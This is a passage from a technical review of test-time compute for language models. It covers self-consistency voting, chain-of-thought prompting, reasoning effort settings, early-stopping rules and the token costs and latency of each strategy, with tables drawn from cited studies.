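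Reasoning can make wrong answers agree more without reducing this share, because their agreement rarely decides the vote. It matters only when the right answer has half the votes or fewer. If six of eight samples are right, for example, the right answer wins whether or not the other two match.

When one to three of a reasoning model's eight samples were right, voting chose the right answer only 9.8% of the time. Picking a sample at random would have been right at least 12.5% of the time, so voting lowered accuracy on these problems. The reasoning models' net gain must therefore have come from problems where at least half the samples were right.

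The figure was 14.4% for the models that didn't reason. The difference is in the direction expected from the collision index, but Althoubi treats it as only suggestive because the p-value was 0.10. Even if the difference is real, each reasoning model had only 47 to 107 such problems, so the lower rate loses about two to five answers out of 1,171. Switching reasoning on also reduced the share of problems on which most of Qwen3's samples were wrong, from an average of 37% to 14% across the ten comparisons.

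For Qwen3, reasoning was a better use of tokens than voting. With the 8B model on MATH-500, voting over eight samples without reasoning took about 9,600 tokens per problem and reached 89.4% accuracy, while one sample with reasoning took about 5,300 tokens and reached 94.8%. The 32B model showed the same pattern. Voting is still faster if its samples run in parallel.

### Weighting votes by confidence

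A wrong answer can win a majority vote when enough samples repeat it. One possible remedy is to give more weight to samples in which the model seems more certain. Althoubi compared seven versions of this with a plain majority vote on eight models and five benchmarks, making 280 comparisons. Six versions each used one signal, such as the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the response or the number of hedging words, and the seventh combined all six.

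None of the comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five reached the 5% threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, but they differed too rarely for this to matter. On MATH-500, the largest benchmark, the average improvement was 0.15 points.

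This null result makes it more likely that the two-problem advantage for weighted voting in *The Sequential Edge* was due to chance, although that experiment used a different method to weight chains.

For the 8B model, a high probability for an answer's tokens raised its combined score with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. Althoubi's explanation is that a long chain of reasoning determines the answer before the model writes it down, so the probability reflects how strongly the chain points to that answer, whether or not it is right. The 32B model showed no such reversal, so a confidence rule tuned on one model may not work on another.

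### Harder questions

Voting raised the reasoning models' accuracy much more on the harder benchmarks. The third column shows the number of extra calls per extra correct answer, and the last column shows that number multiplied by the average sample length.

| Benchmark | Gain from eight samples, reasoning models | Extra calls per extra correct answer | Extra tokens per extra correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
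| MATH-500 | 1.1 points | 636 | 3.3 million |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 points | 132 | 1.5 million |
| AIME | 9.2 points | 76 | 1.2 million |

An AIME sample is about three times as long as a MATH-500 sample, but each extra correct answer on AIME still takes less than half as many tokens as one on MATH-500. AIME has only 90 problems, so the 9.2 points amount to about eight problems per model.

On these two harder sets, the models without reasoning gained less, 4.7 points on AIME and 3.5 on GPQA-Diamond, despite having more room to improve. With reasoning off, most of Qwen3-8B's samples were wrong on 80% of AIME problems, compared with 17% with reasoning on. Sampling helps most when a model can often solve a problem but doesn't do so reliably. Bahuguna found in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) that voting can even lower smaller models' accuracy on most of the hard science questions tested.

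How much self-consistency still helps therefore depends on the questions as much as on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no room to improve on MATH-500, but on a harder test it might have had as much room as the open reasoning models had on AIME. Those open models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the figures can't be applied directly to the largest current models. The largest models also give developers less control over sampling. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit the temperature setting from their requests, so they can still ask the same question several times but can't adjust how much the answers vary.

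### Which models gain from chain-of-thought prompts

GPT-4, the strongest model in early 2023, was among the models that gained most from a CoT prompt. *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit et al., 2024) tested six models on 198 multiple-choice questions about commonsense, science and medicine. It scored the answers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-4 from 0.71 to 0.80, and a longer version of the phrase raised it to 0.83. The short phrase raised GPT-3.5 from 0.61 to 0.66, while Flan-T5, a much smaller Google model, fell from 0.49 to 0.46. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of 0.07 or more, so only GPT-4's gain is large enough to take seriously.

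Scores near the top and bottom of the scale may have hidden differences between prompts. GPT-4 averaged 0.97 on elementary science questions, which left little room for any prompt to improve the score. Flan-T5 averaged 0.02 on medical board questions, barely above guessing. It had plenty of room to improve, but reasoning can't supply medical facts that a model doesn't have.

Two years later, the pattern seemed to have reversed. Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School reported in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025) that CoT prompts mostly help models that don't reason unless asked to, often older or smaller ones, and add almost nothing for reasoning models. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the disagreement to how researchers obtain the direct answer.

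Most studies only ask the model for a direct answer. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning anyway. They therefore measured the gain from CoT against two baselines on 36 models. For the requested baseline, they told the model to give only its final answer. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason.

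Many models did not follow the instruction to answer directly. On MATH-500, the 29 smaller open models in the study gave answers longer than 16 tokens 43% of the time. About two thirds of these long answers contained reasoning, and the rest mostly restated the question or added other text. On the questions that models answered at length, they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% when forced to answer immediately and 46.9% with a CoT prompt. These long "direct" answers therefore already had about 70% of the gain that a CoT prompt gives over immediate answers.

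Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, was the most accurate of the 36. Ariel and colleagues ran it with its reasoning mode off. The table shows its gain from CoT by each measure.

| Benchmark | Long answers despite the request | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 points | 6.1 points |
| MATH-500 | 79% | 2.7 points | 16.0 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 39% | 8.0 points | 16.2 points |

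A formula explains most of the difference on MATH-500. If long answers do as well as CoT answers and short ones do no better than forced ones, CoT's gain over requested answers should equal its gain over forced answers multiplied by the share of short answers. For Qwen4-Max this gives 16.0 × 0.21, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

The choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit. Switching baselines reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs. Among the 29 smaller models, those with higher accuracy on MATH-500 gained far more from CoT when Ariel and colleagues compared it with forced answers. A model ten points more accurate than another on the baseline gained about 11 points more. With requested answers, the difference was 0.3 points. Written reasoning still helped the stronger models, but their accuracy with requested answers already included much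 of that benefit.

The forced figure is closer to what written reasoning adds, although writing the start of the reply can disturb some models, and one model in the study behaved unusually. On HotpotQA, which mainly requires finding and connecting facts, the median gain was only 0.7 points, consistent with the survey by Sprague and colleagues.

When a zero-shot prompt contained no instruction about showing working, all the GSM8K answers from the 29 models were longer than 16 tokens. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still longer than that. A developer who sends a plain mathematics question is probably already paying for written steps, so adding "think step by step" may not change the bill or the accuracy much.

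### The best strategy varies too

The gains from other strategies also depend on the model, sometimes because the procedure doesn't run as intended. For example, Reflexion never retried on the smallest Qwen2.5 model because the model approved all its own answers.

In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 models could identify software packages containing malicious code, using five prompting strategies. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses malicious packages or flags safe ones. GPT-4.1 scored at least 0.95 with every strategy, so the choice of strategy made little difference. Self-consistency raised the score of Phi-4, a 15-billion-parameter model, from about 0.15 with a plain prompt to between 0.86 and 0.92. Gemma 4, which has about twice as many parameters, dropped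 from 1.0 with a plain prompt to 0.30 with self-consistency.

The details deserve little weight because the test used 103 files, of which ten were malicious, and the self-consistency results are odd. At temperature 0, repeated samples should be nearly identical, so voting should give about the same result as a single chain of thought. Yet Phi-4 scored 0.55 with CoT at temperature 0 and 0.86 with self-consistency. Something besides voting must have differed, perhaps the wording of the prompts or the way the program read the answers. The experiment still shows that a ranking of prompts on one model can be badly wrong for another.

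### What developers advise for reasoning models

In *Reasoning best practices*, OpenAI advises against prompts such as "think step by step" for reasoning models, because these models already reason internally and the instruction can make results worse. It recommends short, direct prompts, with worked examples only if a prompt without them fails. OpenAI wrote this advice for o3 and o4-mini and gives no test results for it, but it fits the experiment by Aali and colleagues, in which a CoT prompt brought no clear gain for o3-mini.

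OpenAI changed its advice in later guides, recommending for GPT-5.5 that prompts describe the desired result and leave out step-by-step instructions unless the exact path matters. This advice agrees with the legal experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which a fixed sequence of steps lowered most reasoning models' scores. The GPT-6.2 guide contains no advice on CoT prompts. Developers instead control reasoning with an effort setting, and OpenAI suggests starting at medium.

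*Steering thinking* describes a similar approach from Anthropic, in which Claude models decide for each request whether to think and for how long, while the developer sets an effort level and can add guidance in the prompt. Anthropic's older tips recommend starting with general instructions and giving more detailed steps only if those don't work. They reserve ordinary CoT prompts for cases where thinking is off.

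Those cases are becoming rarer. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Some cheaper models still do. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna among the models that can run without reasoning. A CoT prompt is still worth testing on such models.

### Turning up the reasoning effort

When a model has an effort setting, users have to choose how much reasoning to use. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) compared models with and without reasoning on seven benchmarks. They divided the gain in percentage points by the increase in tokens, so a five-point gain for five times the tokens scores 1. Reasoning scored highest on AIME 2025 and averaged above 1 on programming and on following detailed instructions. It scored low on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge.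 CoT prompts showed much the same pattern on older models.

They also measured the effect of raising the effort level of a model that was already reasoning. The token figures below are approximations derived from their published scores. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields.

| Model | Benchmark | Change in effort | Change in accuracy | Tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
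| GPT-5.5 | GPQA-Diamond | High to extra high | +0.3 points | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5 | HLE | High to extra high | +1.3 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro | Medium to extra high | +1.5 | 6 times |
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | Medium to extra high | +2.3 | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Medium to extra high | −0.5 | 3 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA-Diamond | High to maximum | −1.7 | 2.7 times |
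| DeepSeek V4 Pro | HLE | High to maximum | +2.4 | 1.6 times |

Wani and colleagues suggest that the two declines come from overthinking, in which a model reaches a correct answer but keeps reasoning and abandons it. The evidence for this is weak, because GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions and a drop of 1.7 points is only about three of them. The gain on AIME 2025 is also small, at less than one problem out of 30. The HLE results are more reliable, since 1.3 and 2.4 points there correspond to about 32 and 60 questions. For these two models, the highest effort level produced a measurable gain on the hardest questions and little or no gain on GPQA-Diamond.

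## Stopping early and choosing which questions get more samples

Extra samples can change the result only on questions where the model's answers vary. If a model gives the same answer every time, a fixed budget of 16 or 40 samples per question wastes most of them. Adaptive methods try to draw more samples only where they could change the answer. Some check after each sample whether to stop, some cut off chains of thought partway through, and others use a first answer to decide whether to do more work.

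### A stopping rule worked through

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced a rule called Adaptive-Consistency. The program repeats three steps:

1. Draw a sample and add its answer to the count.
2. Calculate the probability that the leading answer is the one the model is most likely to give.
3. Stop if that probability is above a threshold, normally 95%, or if the count has reached a limit, normally 40.

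To save time, the calculation compares only the two most common answers. Let θ be the leader's share of the votes for those two if sampling went on forever. The program starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *v*₁ votes for the leader and *v*₂ for the runner-up, θ follows a Beta(*v*₁ + 1, *v*₂ + 1) distribution, and the probability in step 2 is the part of that distribution above 0.5. If the first *m* samples all agree, this is

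P(θ > 0.5) = ∫ (*m* + 1) θᵐ dθ, for θ from 0.5 to 1, which equals 1 − 0.5^(*m* + 1)

The result is 75% after one sample, 87.5% after two, 93.8% after three and 96.9% after four, so sampling stops after four. If any samples disagree, sampling continues for longer.

| Votes for the runner-up | Votes the leader needs | Probability that the leader is ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 96.9% |
| 1 | 6 | 96.5% |
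| 2 | 8 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 9 | 95.4% |
| 4 | 11 | 96.2% |

On a two-answer question, the program stops by the seventh sample in 87% of runs if each sample is right 90% of the time, but in only 24% of runs if each sample is right 60% of the time.

The 95% threshold averages over all values of θ, so it is not a guarantee for each question. When each sample is right 60% of the time, four samples agree on the right answer 13.0% of the time and on the wrong one 2.6% of the time. About one in six runs that stop after four samples returns the wrong answer, even though a vote over many samples would have found the right one.

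A firm guarantee requires many more samples. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives a stopping rule with at most a 5% chance of ever stopping on an answer that isn't the model's most likely one. The rule needs at least 53 samples before it can stop, even if they all agree, so it never stops early when the limit is 20.

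### What early stopping saves

Aggarwal and colleagues tested their rule on 17 datasets with three long-outdated models, including GPT-3.5. On average, it used 3.3 times fewer samples than a fixed number, usually 40, and lost less than 0.1 points of accuracy. The largest saving was 7.9 times, on true-or-false logic questions. The published averages seem to be averages of each dataset's ratio, which makes the saving look larger. On mathematics, for example, the average number of samples fell from 40 to 13.8, a factor of 2.9, but the published figure is 3.3.

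The saving also depends on how many samples the user would otherwise have drawn. The rule needs at least four samples before it can stop, so a user who would have drawn five can save at most one.

In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared newer rules using the same 16 stored answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B. One rule, early-stopping self-consistency (ESC), stops sampling when the last few answers all agree.

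| Rule | GSM8K accuracy | Samples | MATH accuracy | Samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 4 | 86.2% | 4.0 | 62.5% | 4.0 |
| Always 8 | 88.8% | 8.0 | 70.0% | 8.0 |
| Always 16 | 88.8% | 16.0 | 73.8% | 16.0 |
| ESC, two in a row | 88.8% | 2.8 | 70.0% | 3.7 |
| ESC, three in a row | 88.8% | 4.3 | 73.8% | 6.0 |
| A rule with a formal guarantee | 88.8% | 15.8 | 73.8% | 15.8 |

Stopping after three matching answers was as accurate as the full 16-sample vote, with 27% of the samples on GSM8K and 38% on MATH. It also beat fixed budgets of similar size, but by only a few of the 80 questions in each test. None of the rules beat the full vote, because they are designed to predict its result and so repeat its mistakes.

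Other rules use more than the answers. *Reasoning Aware Self-Consistency* (2024) also scores the quality of the reasoning and stops when several good chains agree. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a method that uses the model's token probabilities in a similar way. It also describes two methods, DSC and BlendASC, that allocate samples across a set of questions according to their difficulty or uncertainty.

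Suppose a developer has 100 questions and a budget that averages 16 samples per question. If the developer stops after four samples on 70 of them, the other 30 can have 44 each. With an average of five, the other 30 can have only about seven each, so moving samples between questions matters most when the budget is large.

### Refusing to answer

Liu and colleagues also let their rule return no answer when the votes were too close to settle within the budget. It returned answers to 65 of the 80 GSM8K questions, of which 93.8% were correct, and to 40 of the 80 MATH questions, of which 82.5% were correct.

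Their abstract describes the refused MATH questions as ones the model can't solve, but the 16-sample vote was right on 26 of those 40. The rule did refuse 14 of the 21 MATH questions that the vote got wrong, and it answered the other seven. Disagreement between samples is therefore a useful warning on this test, but for a third of the errors the samples disagreed too little to trigger a refusal. A developer can send refused questions to a person or a stronger model, if it is acceptable to send many that the first model would have got right.

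### The cost in waiting time

A program that checks the count after every sample can't run the samples in parallel. In the example from the first section, five chains in parallel took 7.8 seconds. Four chains of 300 tokens in sequence take 24 seconds, so stopping after four saves about a fifth of the output tokens but triples the wait.

Drawing samples in batches reduces the delay. Adaptive-Consistency can't stop before the fourth sample, so the first four can run together without wasting any. If they split three to one, it needs at least three more before it can stop, and those can also run together. On a question where each sample has a 90% chance of being right, one or two batches are enough in 87% of runs. Harder questions need more batches, and Sultan and Astudillo (2025) point out in *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* that the waiting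 time grows in proportion to the number of batches.

### Cutting chains short

*Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) notes another limit of sequential rules, that each chain runs to the end once it has started. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per chain, so some newer methods start all the chains together and stop some or all of them partway through.

Sultan and Astudillo's method regularly drops chains in which the model has low confidence, but keeps enough of the others to cover all the distinct tokens written so far, which is meant to preserve different approaches. With five models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, it often saved 10 to 35% of tokens without losing accuracy. These savings depend on how often the method prunes chains, and Sultan and Astudillo report them for the pruning interval at which accuracy matched that of the full vote. A developer would have to choose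 the interval in advance.

In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 16 full chains per problem to set a confidence threshold, then cut off any later chain whose average confidence over about 2,000 tokens fell below it. They stopped sampling once one answer held 95% of the weighted vote. On four sets of competition problems, the method used 19 to 59% fewer tokens than a vote over 512 chains with a low threshold, and 44 to 85% fewer with a high one.

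This method discards votes, so it can return a different answer from the full vote. The aggressive threshold raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.8% to 77.6% on one set, but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 93.3% to 92.4% on another. The first change is about two problems out of 30. Althoubi found no benefit from weighting votes by confidence, but used only eight samples and didn't discard any. Fu and colleagues describe chains that are confident but wrong as a key limitation.

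On AIME 2024, the aggressive threshold cut the DeepSeek model's token use by 78%, but the model still wrote 2.6 million tokens per problem, equivalent to 112 full chains. The method starts with 16 complete chains, so it saves nothing for someone who planned to draw ten.

In *MARS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) interrupted each running chain every 2,048 tokens to get its current answer. Suppose 300 of 512 chains give one answer and 150 give another. If only 20 chains are still running, the leading answer will win, because even if all 20 switched to the runner-up, it would be ahead by 280 to 170. If 400 are still running, enough could switch to erase the lead. The method estimates each chain's chance of switching and stops when the lead is large enough to hold despite the likely switches. This used 25 to 47% fewer tokens than the full vote, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points.

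Stopping once the leading answer had been stable for a while was much less reliable. On one hard problem, 89% of the chains first favoured a wrong answer, and the right one overtook it only later. When Chen and colleagues tested such a rule, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on a competition set fell from 70% to 35%. They had to adapt the rule because they checked answers less often. With the rule's original settings, the model kept its accuracy but used at most 4% fewer tokens.

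### Doing more only after a doubtful first answer

A developer can also generate one answer and use the model's confidence in it to decide whether to generate more. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, used this method to choose between one greedy answer and a vote over five samples, testing two models of up to one billion parameters. The vote corrected 4 to 12.5% of the greedy answers but changed another 3 to 10.5% from right to wrong. In one setting, the vote scored 9.5%, three points below greedy decoding.

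Their confidence check skipped 45 to 99% of the votes, which cut computation by 36 to 79%. It kept about 98% of the accuracy of always voting, although the lower end of the margin of error was between 76 and 86%. Where it skipped 99% of the votes, the result mostly shows that voting added little. The check didn't recover the accuracy lost when voting did harm. In 80 to 90% of those cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes.

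Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering*, decided when to refine an answer in a similar way. If the model's confidence in the least certain token of its first answer is above a threshold, the program returns that answer. Otherwise the model writes and answers five smaller questions, then tries the original again with up to four different pairs of them. A new answer replaces the first only if the model is more confident in it by a set margin. The margin is necessary because adding smaller questions raised the model's confidence even when its answer was wrong.

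This raised Qwen2.5-7B from 67.1% to 69.2% on MMLU and from 38.6% to 44.3% on MMLU-Pro, and GPT-4o from 85.0% to 86.2% on MMLU. The baseline was a direct answer, which takes much less compute. A full refinement can take 15 calls, so if 30% of questions trigger one and the rest take a single call, the average is 5.2 calls per question. Jang and colleagues didn't test whether a majority vote over five samples, or one ordinary chain of thought, would have done as well.

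### Voting that hurts most questions but raises the average

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering it on most questions, if the gains on the rest are larger than the losses. Suppose that on six questions out of ten the right answer has a 20% chance and some wrong answer is more likely, while on the other four the right answer has a 55% chance. One sample is right 34% of the time on average. With enough votes, accuracy falls to 0% on the six and rises to 100% on the four, so the average becomes 40%.

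Voting also can't lower accuracy on a question by more than 50 points, because a right answer that isn't the most likely one has a probability below 50%. It can raise accuracy by almost 75 points on a question with four options, where a right answer can be the most likely one with a probability just above 25%. For Qwen, the largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 66.

The 56.6% figure is high largely because Qwen's 64-sample vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions. When the vote is wrong, voting has nearly always lowered the chance of a right answer, unless that chance was already zero. The same will happen on any test where the vote is usually wrong. The figure also includes tiny losses, such as a fall from 2% to 0%.

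Qwen's average gain also depends on which questions are counted. Bahuguna used 47 questions to form the hypotheses and kept 151 to test them. Qwen scored 31.8% on those 151 both with and without voting, so the whole gain came from the other 47, which were easier.

### Confident errors

Accuracy would rise if a developer could tell which questions voting would harm. When Bahuguna used the correct answers to choose the best number of samples for each question, accuracy was 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat too high because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to measure accuracy.

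An agreement check fell far short of this. It drew eight samples, returned the leading answer if at least 75% of them agreed on it, and otherwise returned the winner of a vote over 64. For both models, its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always drawing 64. It used 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama, but a fixed budget of that size might have done as well. None of the 22 settings tested gave a meaningful improvement. This is unsurprising because the check returns the winner of a vote either way, so it can do little about a wrong answer that leads throughout.

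High agreement didn't reliably indicate a right answer on these questions. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its samples were divided, although this is based on 35 questions.

A check based on token entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each next token, did no better. It averaged the entropy over chains of about 600 tokens, so it mostly measured how predictable the prose was. Bahuguna later looked at the answer token alone, for Qwen. Samples that disagreed with the majority were typically just as certain, with the chosen answer at least 780 million times as likely as the next option. For the same question, correct samples were no more certain than wrong ones. In the first version of the paper, Bahuguna attributed the failures of both entropy and agreement to confidence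 not tracking correctness. The current version withdraws that explanation and leaves the failure of agreement unexplained.

Stronger models also repeat their errors. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* cites a test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, in which 60% of the wrong answers stayed largely the same when the question was reworded.

A stopping rule based on agreement stops soonest on errors like these. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, its first four samples all repeat that answer in 66% of runs, and Adaptive-Consistency then stops with a calculated confidence of 97%. Early stopping can reduce the number of samples needed for voting at about the same accuracy, but none of these experiments shows that it can detect an error the model makes consistently. Detecting such an error takes other evidence, such as a test, a source document or a different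 method. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) provides some of this evidence by having the model solve each problem both in prose and as a program, and treats agreement between the two as a strong reason to stop, though the model could still misread the question and reach the same wrong answer both ways.

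## Prices, delays and the alternative of a better model

Token counts allow fair comparisons between strategies, but they don't measure how much users pay or how long they wait. Prices per token differ by a factor of 80 among the models in the next table, so the choice of model can affect the bill more than the choice of strategy.

### Current prices

These are prices per million tokens in late 2026. They come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, an earlier OpenAI list for GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Cached input is text the provider has recently processed and stored.

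| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Output costs five times as much as input on all four models. The worked example in the first section used the same ratio, so its units convert directly into money. The next table gives the cost of 1,000 such tasks, assuming the program sends the full prompt in every call.

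| Strategy | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | $0.10 | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| Chain-of-thought | $0.20 | $4.00 | $16.00 |
| Self-consistency, five samples | $1.00 | $20.00 | $80.00 |
| Reflexion, two retries | $1.10 | $21.92 | $87.68 |
| Draft synthesis, five drafts | $1.35 | $27.00 | $108.00 |

These figures leave out hidden reasoning. Luna can run without it, but larger models usually generate some. If each call to Sol used 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens, 1,000 tasks would cost $12 with zero-shot prompting and $70 with five-sample self-consistency, which is about six times as much instead of ten.

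Caching matters most when the prompt is long. Suppose a program asks Sol five times about a 20,000-token report and gets 300 tokens back each time. Without caching, the five calls cost 21.5 cents. With caching, they cost 7.3 cents, because the program pays 25% extra for the report's tokens in the first call to store them for 30 minutes, then a twentieth of the normal price to reuse them in the other four. A single call without caching costs 4.3 cents, so four more votes add 70% to the bill. The program has to send the first call slightly before the others so that the report is in the cache when they need it.

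Users who can wait pay less. Batch processing, in which the provider returns the results later, halves the price of input and output at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI also takes 30% off eligible background requests if it has two hours to finish them, or 40% if it has eight. With self-consistency, users can send all the calls together and wait once. The Reflexion run in the worked example has seven calls that must run one after another, so with a two-hour window for each it could take up to 14 hours. OpenAI's Fast mode gives faster responses at double the price.

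### Paying for more reasoning

Instead of changing the prompt, a developer can raise a reasoning model's effort setting and pay for the extra hidden tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five effort levels, from low to max. Some models also have a "none" level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists medium as that model's default.

In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) asked for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle and recorded what the prompt cost at the three highest levels.

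| Effort | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 2.41¢ | 11.55¢ | 18.37¢ |
| Extra high | 6.74¢ | 17.70¢ | 33.85¢ |
| Max | 13.69¢ | 88.71¢ | 63.21¢ |

Each figure comes from one drawing, so another run could cost noticeably more or less. Still, going from high to max multiplied the cost by about six on Sol and eight on GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens are 20% cheaper than its predecessor's, but at max it wrote about 22,000 of them instead of 13,000, so it cost 40% more.

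One drawing by Sol at max costs slightly more than five at high effort. At 50 tokens a second, the speed assumed in the first section, the max drawing takes about four and a half minutes, while five parallel drawings at high effort take about 50 seconds. Which option gives the better picture can't be judged from their prices. On the benchmarks that Wani and colleagues collected, the highest effort levels brought measurable gains only on very hard questions.

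GPT-6.2 Astra at high effort cost less than Sol at max effort. Anyone considering raising the effort on a cheap model should therefore also try a better model at its ordinary setting.

### Waiting for the slowest call

A long chain or a busy server can delay any call in a parallel vote, and the vote has to wait for the slowest one. If 5% of calls are slow and the delays are independent, the probability that at least one of ten calls is slow is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a normal call takes 6 seconds and a slow one takes 20, a single call takes 6.7 seconds on average and a ten-call vote takes 11.6 seconds.

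If the vote needs only nine of the ten answers, it is delayed only when two or more calls are slow, which happens 8.6% of the time. But a call may be slow because the problem required longer reasoning, so ignoring late answers can bias the vote towards answers with shorter reasoning. A safer rule is to stop waiting as soon as one answer has six of the ten votes, since the remaining calls can't change the result.

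In a sequential strategy, every slow call adds to the user's wait. If 5% of calls are again slow, Reflexion's seven calls include at least one slow call 30% of the time.

### The price of a point on a finance exam

Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, measured scores, time and cost together. They gave 23 models mock papers for Level III of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, the last of three levels for investment professionals. The papers had 60 multiple-choice questions and 43 essay questions. The models used a plain prompt, self-consistency and Self-Discover, a prompt that tells a model to choose the types of reasoning a problem needs, adapt them to the question and follow the resulting plan.

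The table shows averages for the multiple-choice questions. The last column divides the extra cost over zero-shot by the extra percentage points.

| Strategy | Score | Seconds | Cost | Extra cost per extra point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 61.8% | 6.0 | $0.255 | |
| Self-Discover | 68.6% | 14.9 | $0.686 | $0.06 |
| Self-consistency, three samples | 69.1% | 37.9 | $1.701 | $0.20 |
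| Self-consistency, five samples | 69.6% | 63.1 | $2.840 | $0.33 |

The paper gives costs "per task", but each figure almost certainly covers all 60 questions, because few of these models could generate 25 cents' worth of text in six seconds.

Five-sample self-consistency gained 7.8 points at 11.1 times the cost of the plain prompt, and Self-Discover gained 6.8 points at 2.7 times the cost. The fifth column overstates the value of voting because it spreads the cost over gains that a cheaper strategy already provides. Moving from Self-Discover to five samples costs $2.15 more for one more point, about 34 times the extra cost per point of moving from the plain prompt to Self-Discover. One point is only 0.6 of a question per model, so the difference could be due to chance.

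The experiment didn't test chain of thought with just one sample, which would have been the most useful comparison. One sample would have cost about $0.57, less than Self-Discover, and taken about 12.6 seconds, since the three-sample and five-sample runs both averaged that per sample. Much of the 7.8-point gain may come from written reasoning, especially as going from three samples to five added only half a point. The constant time per sample also shows that the calls ran one after another. In parallel, five samples would have taken little more than 13 seconds, unless one of them was slow.

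Essays have no matching answers to count, so each model rated its own drafts from 0 to 10 and submitted the one it rated highest. GPT-4.1 then graded the essays out of 100.

| Strategy | Score | Seconds | Cost | Extra cost per extra point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 57.4 | 15.2 | $0.387 | |
| Self-Discover | 46.3 | 25.3 | $0.703 | Score fell |
| Best of three drafts | 60.4 | 69.8 | $2.089 | $0.56 |
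| Best of five drafts | 61.0 | 130.5 | $3.390 | $0.82 |

Each point cost more than twice as much here as on the multiple-choice questions. Self-Discover, which was good value on those questions, lowered the score here by 11 points. Shetty and colleagues suggest that this kind of planning doesn't suit answers that have to match a marking scheme closely.

The gain of three to four points also depends on one LLM judge, GPT-4.1. A certified human grader marked the best-of-three essays and gave them 5.6 points more than GPT-4.1 did on average, but the difference ranged from 3.3 points lower to 14.1 points higher, depending on which model wrote the essays. Nobody marked the zero-shot essays by hand, so a human grader might have found a larger gain or none.

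### An index that combines accuracy and tokens

McDonald, Colosimo and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Afford The Perfect Prompt?*, proposed a single score for comparing strategies, the Economical Prompting Index (EPI):

EPI = A × e^(−C × T)

A is accuracy between 0 and 1, T is the average number of input and output tokens per question, and C is a "cost concern" that the user chooses. If C is 0, the index equals accuracy. If C is larger, each extra token lowers the index by a fixed proportion.

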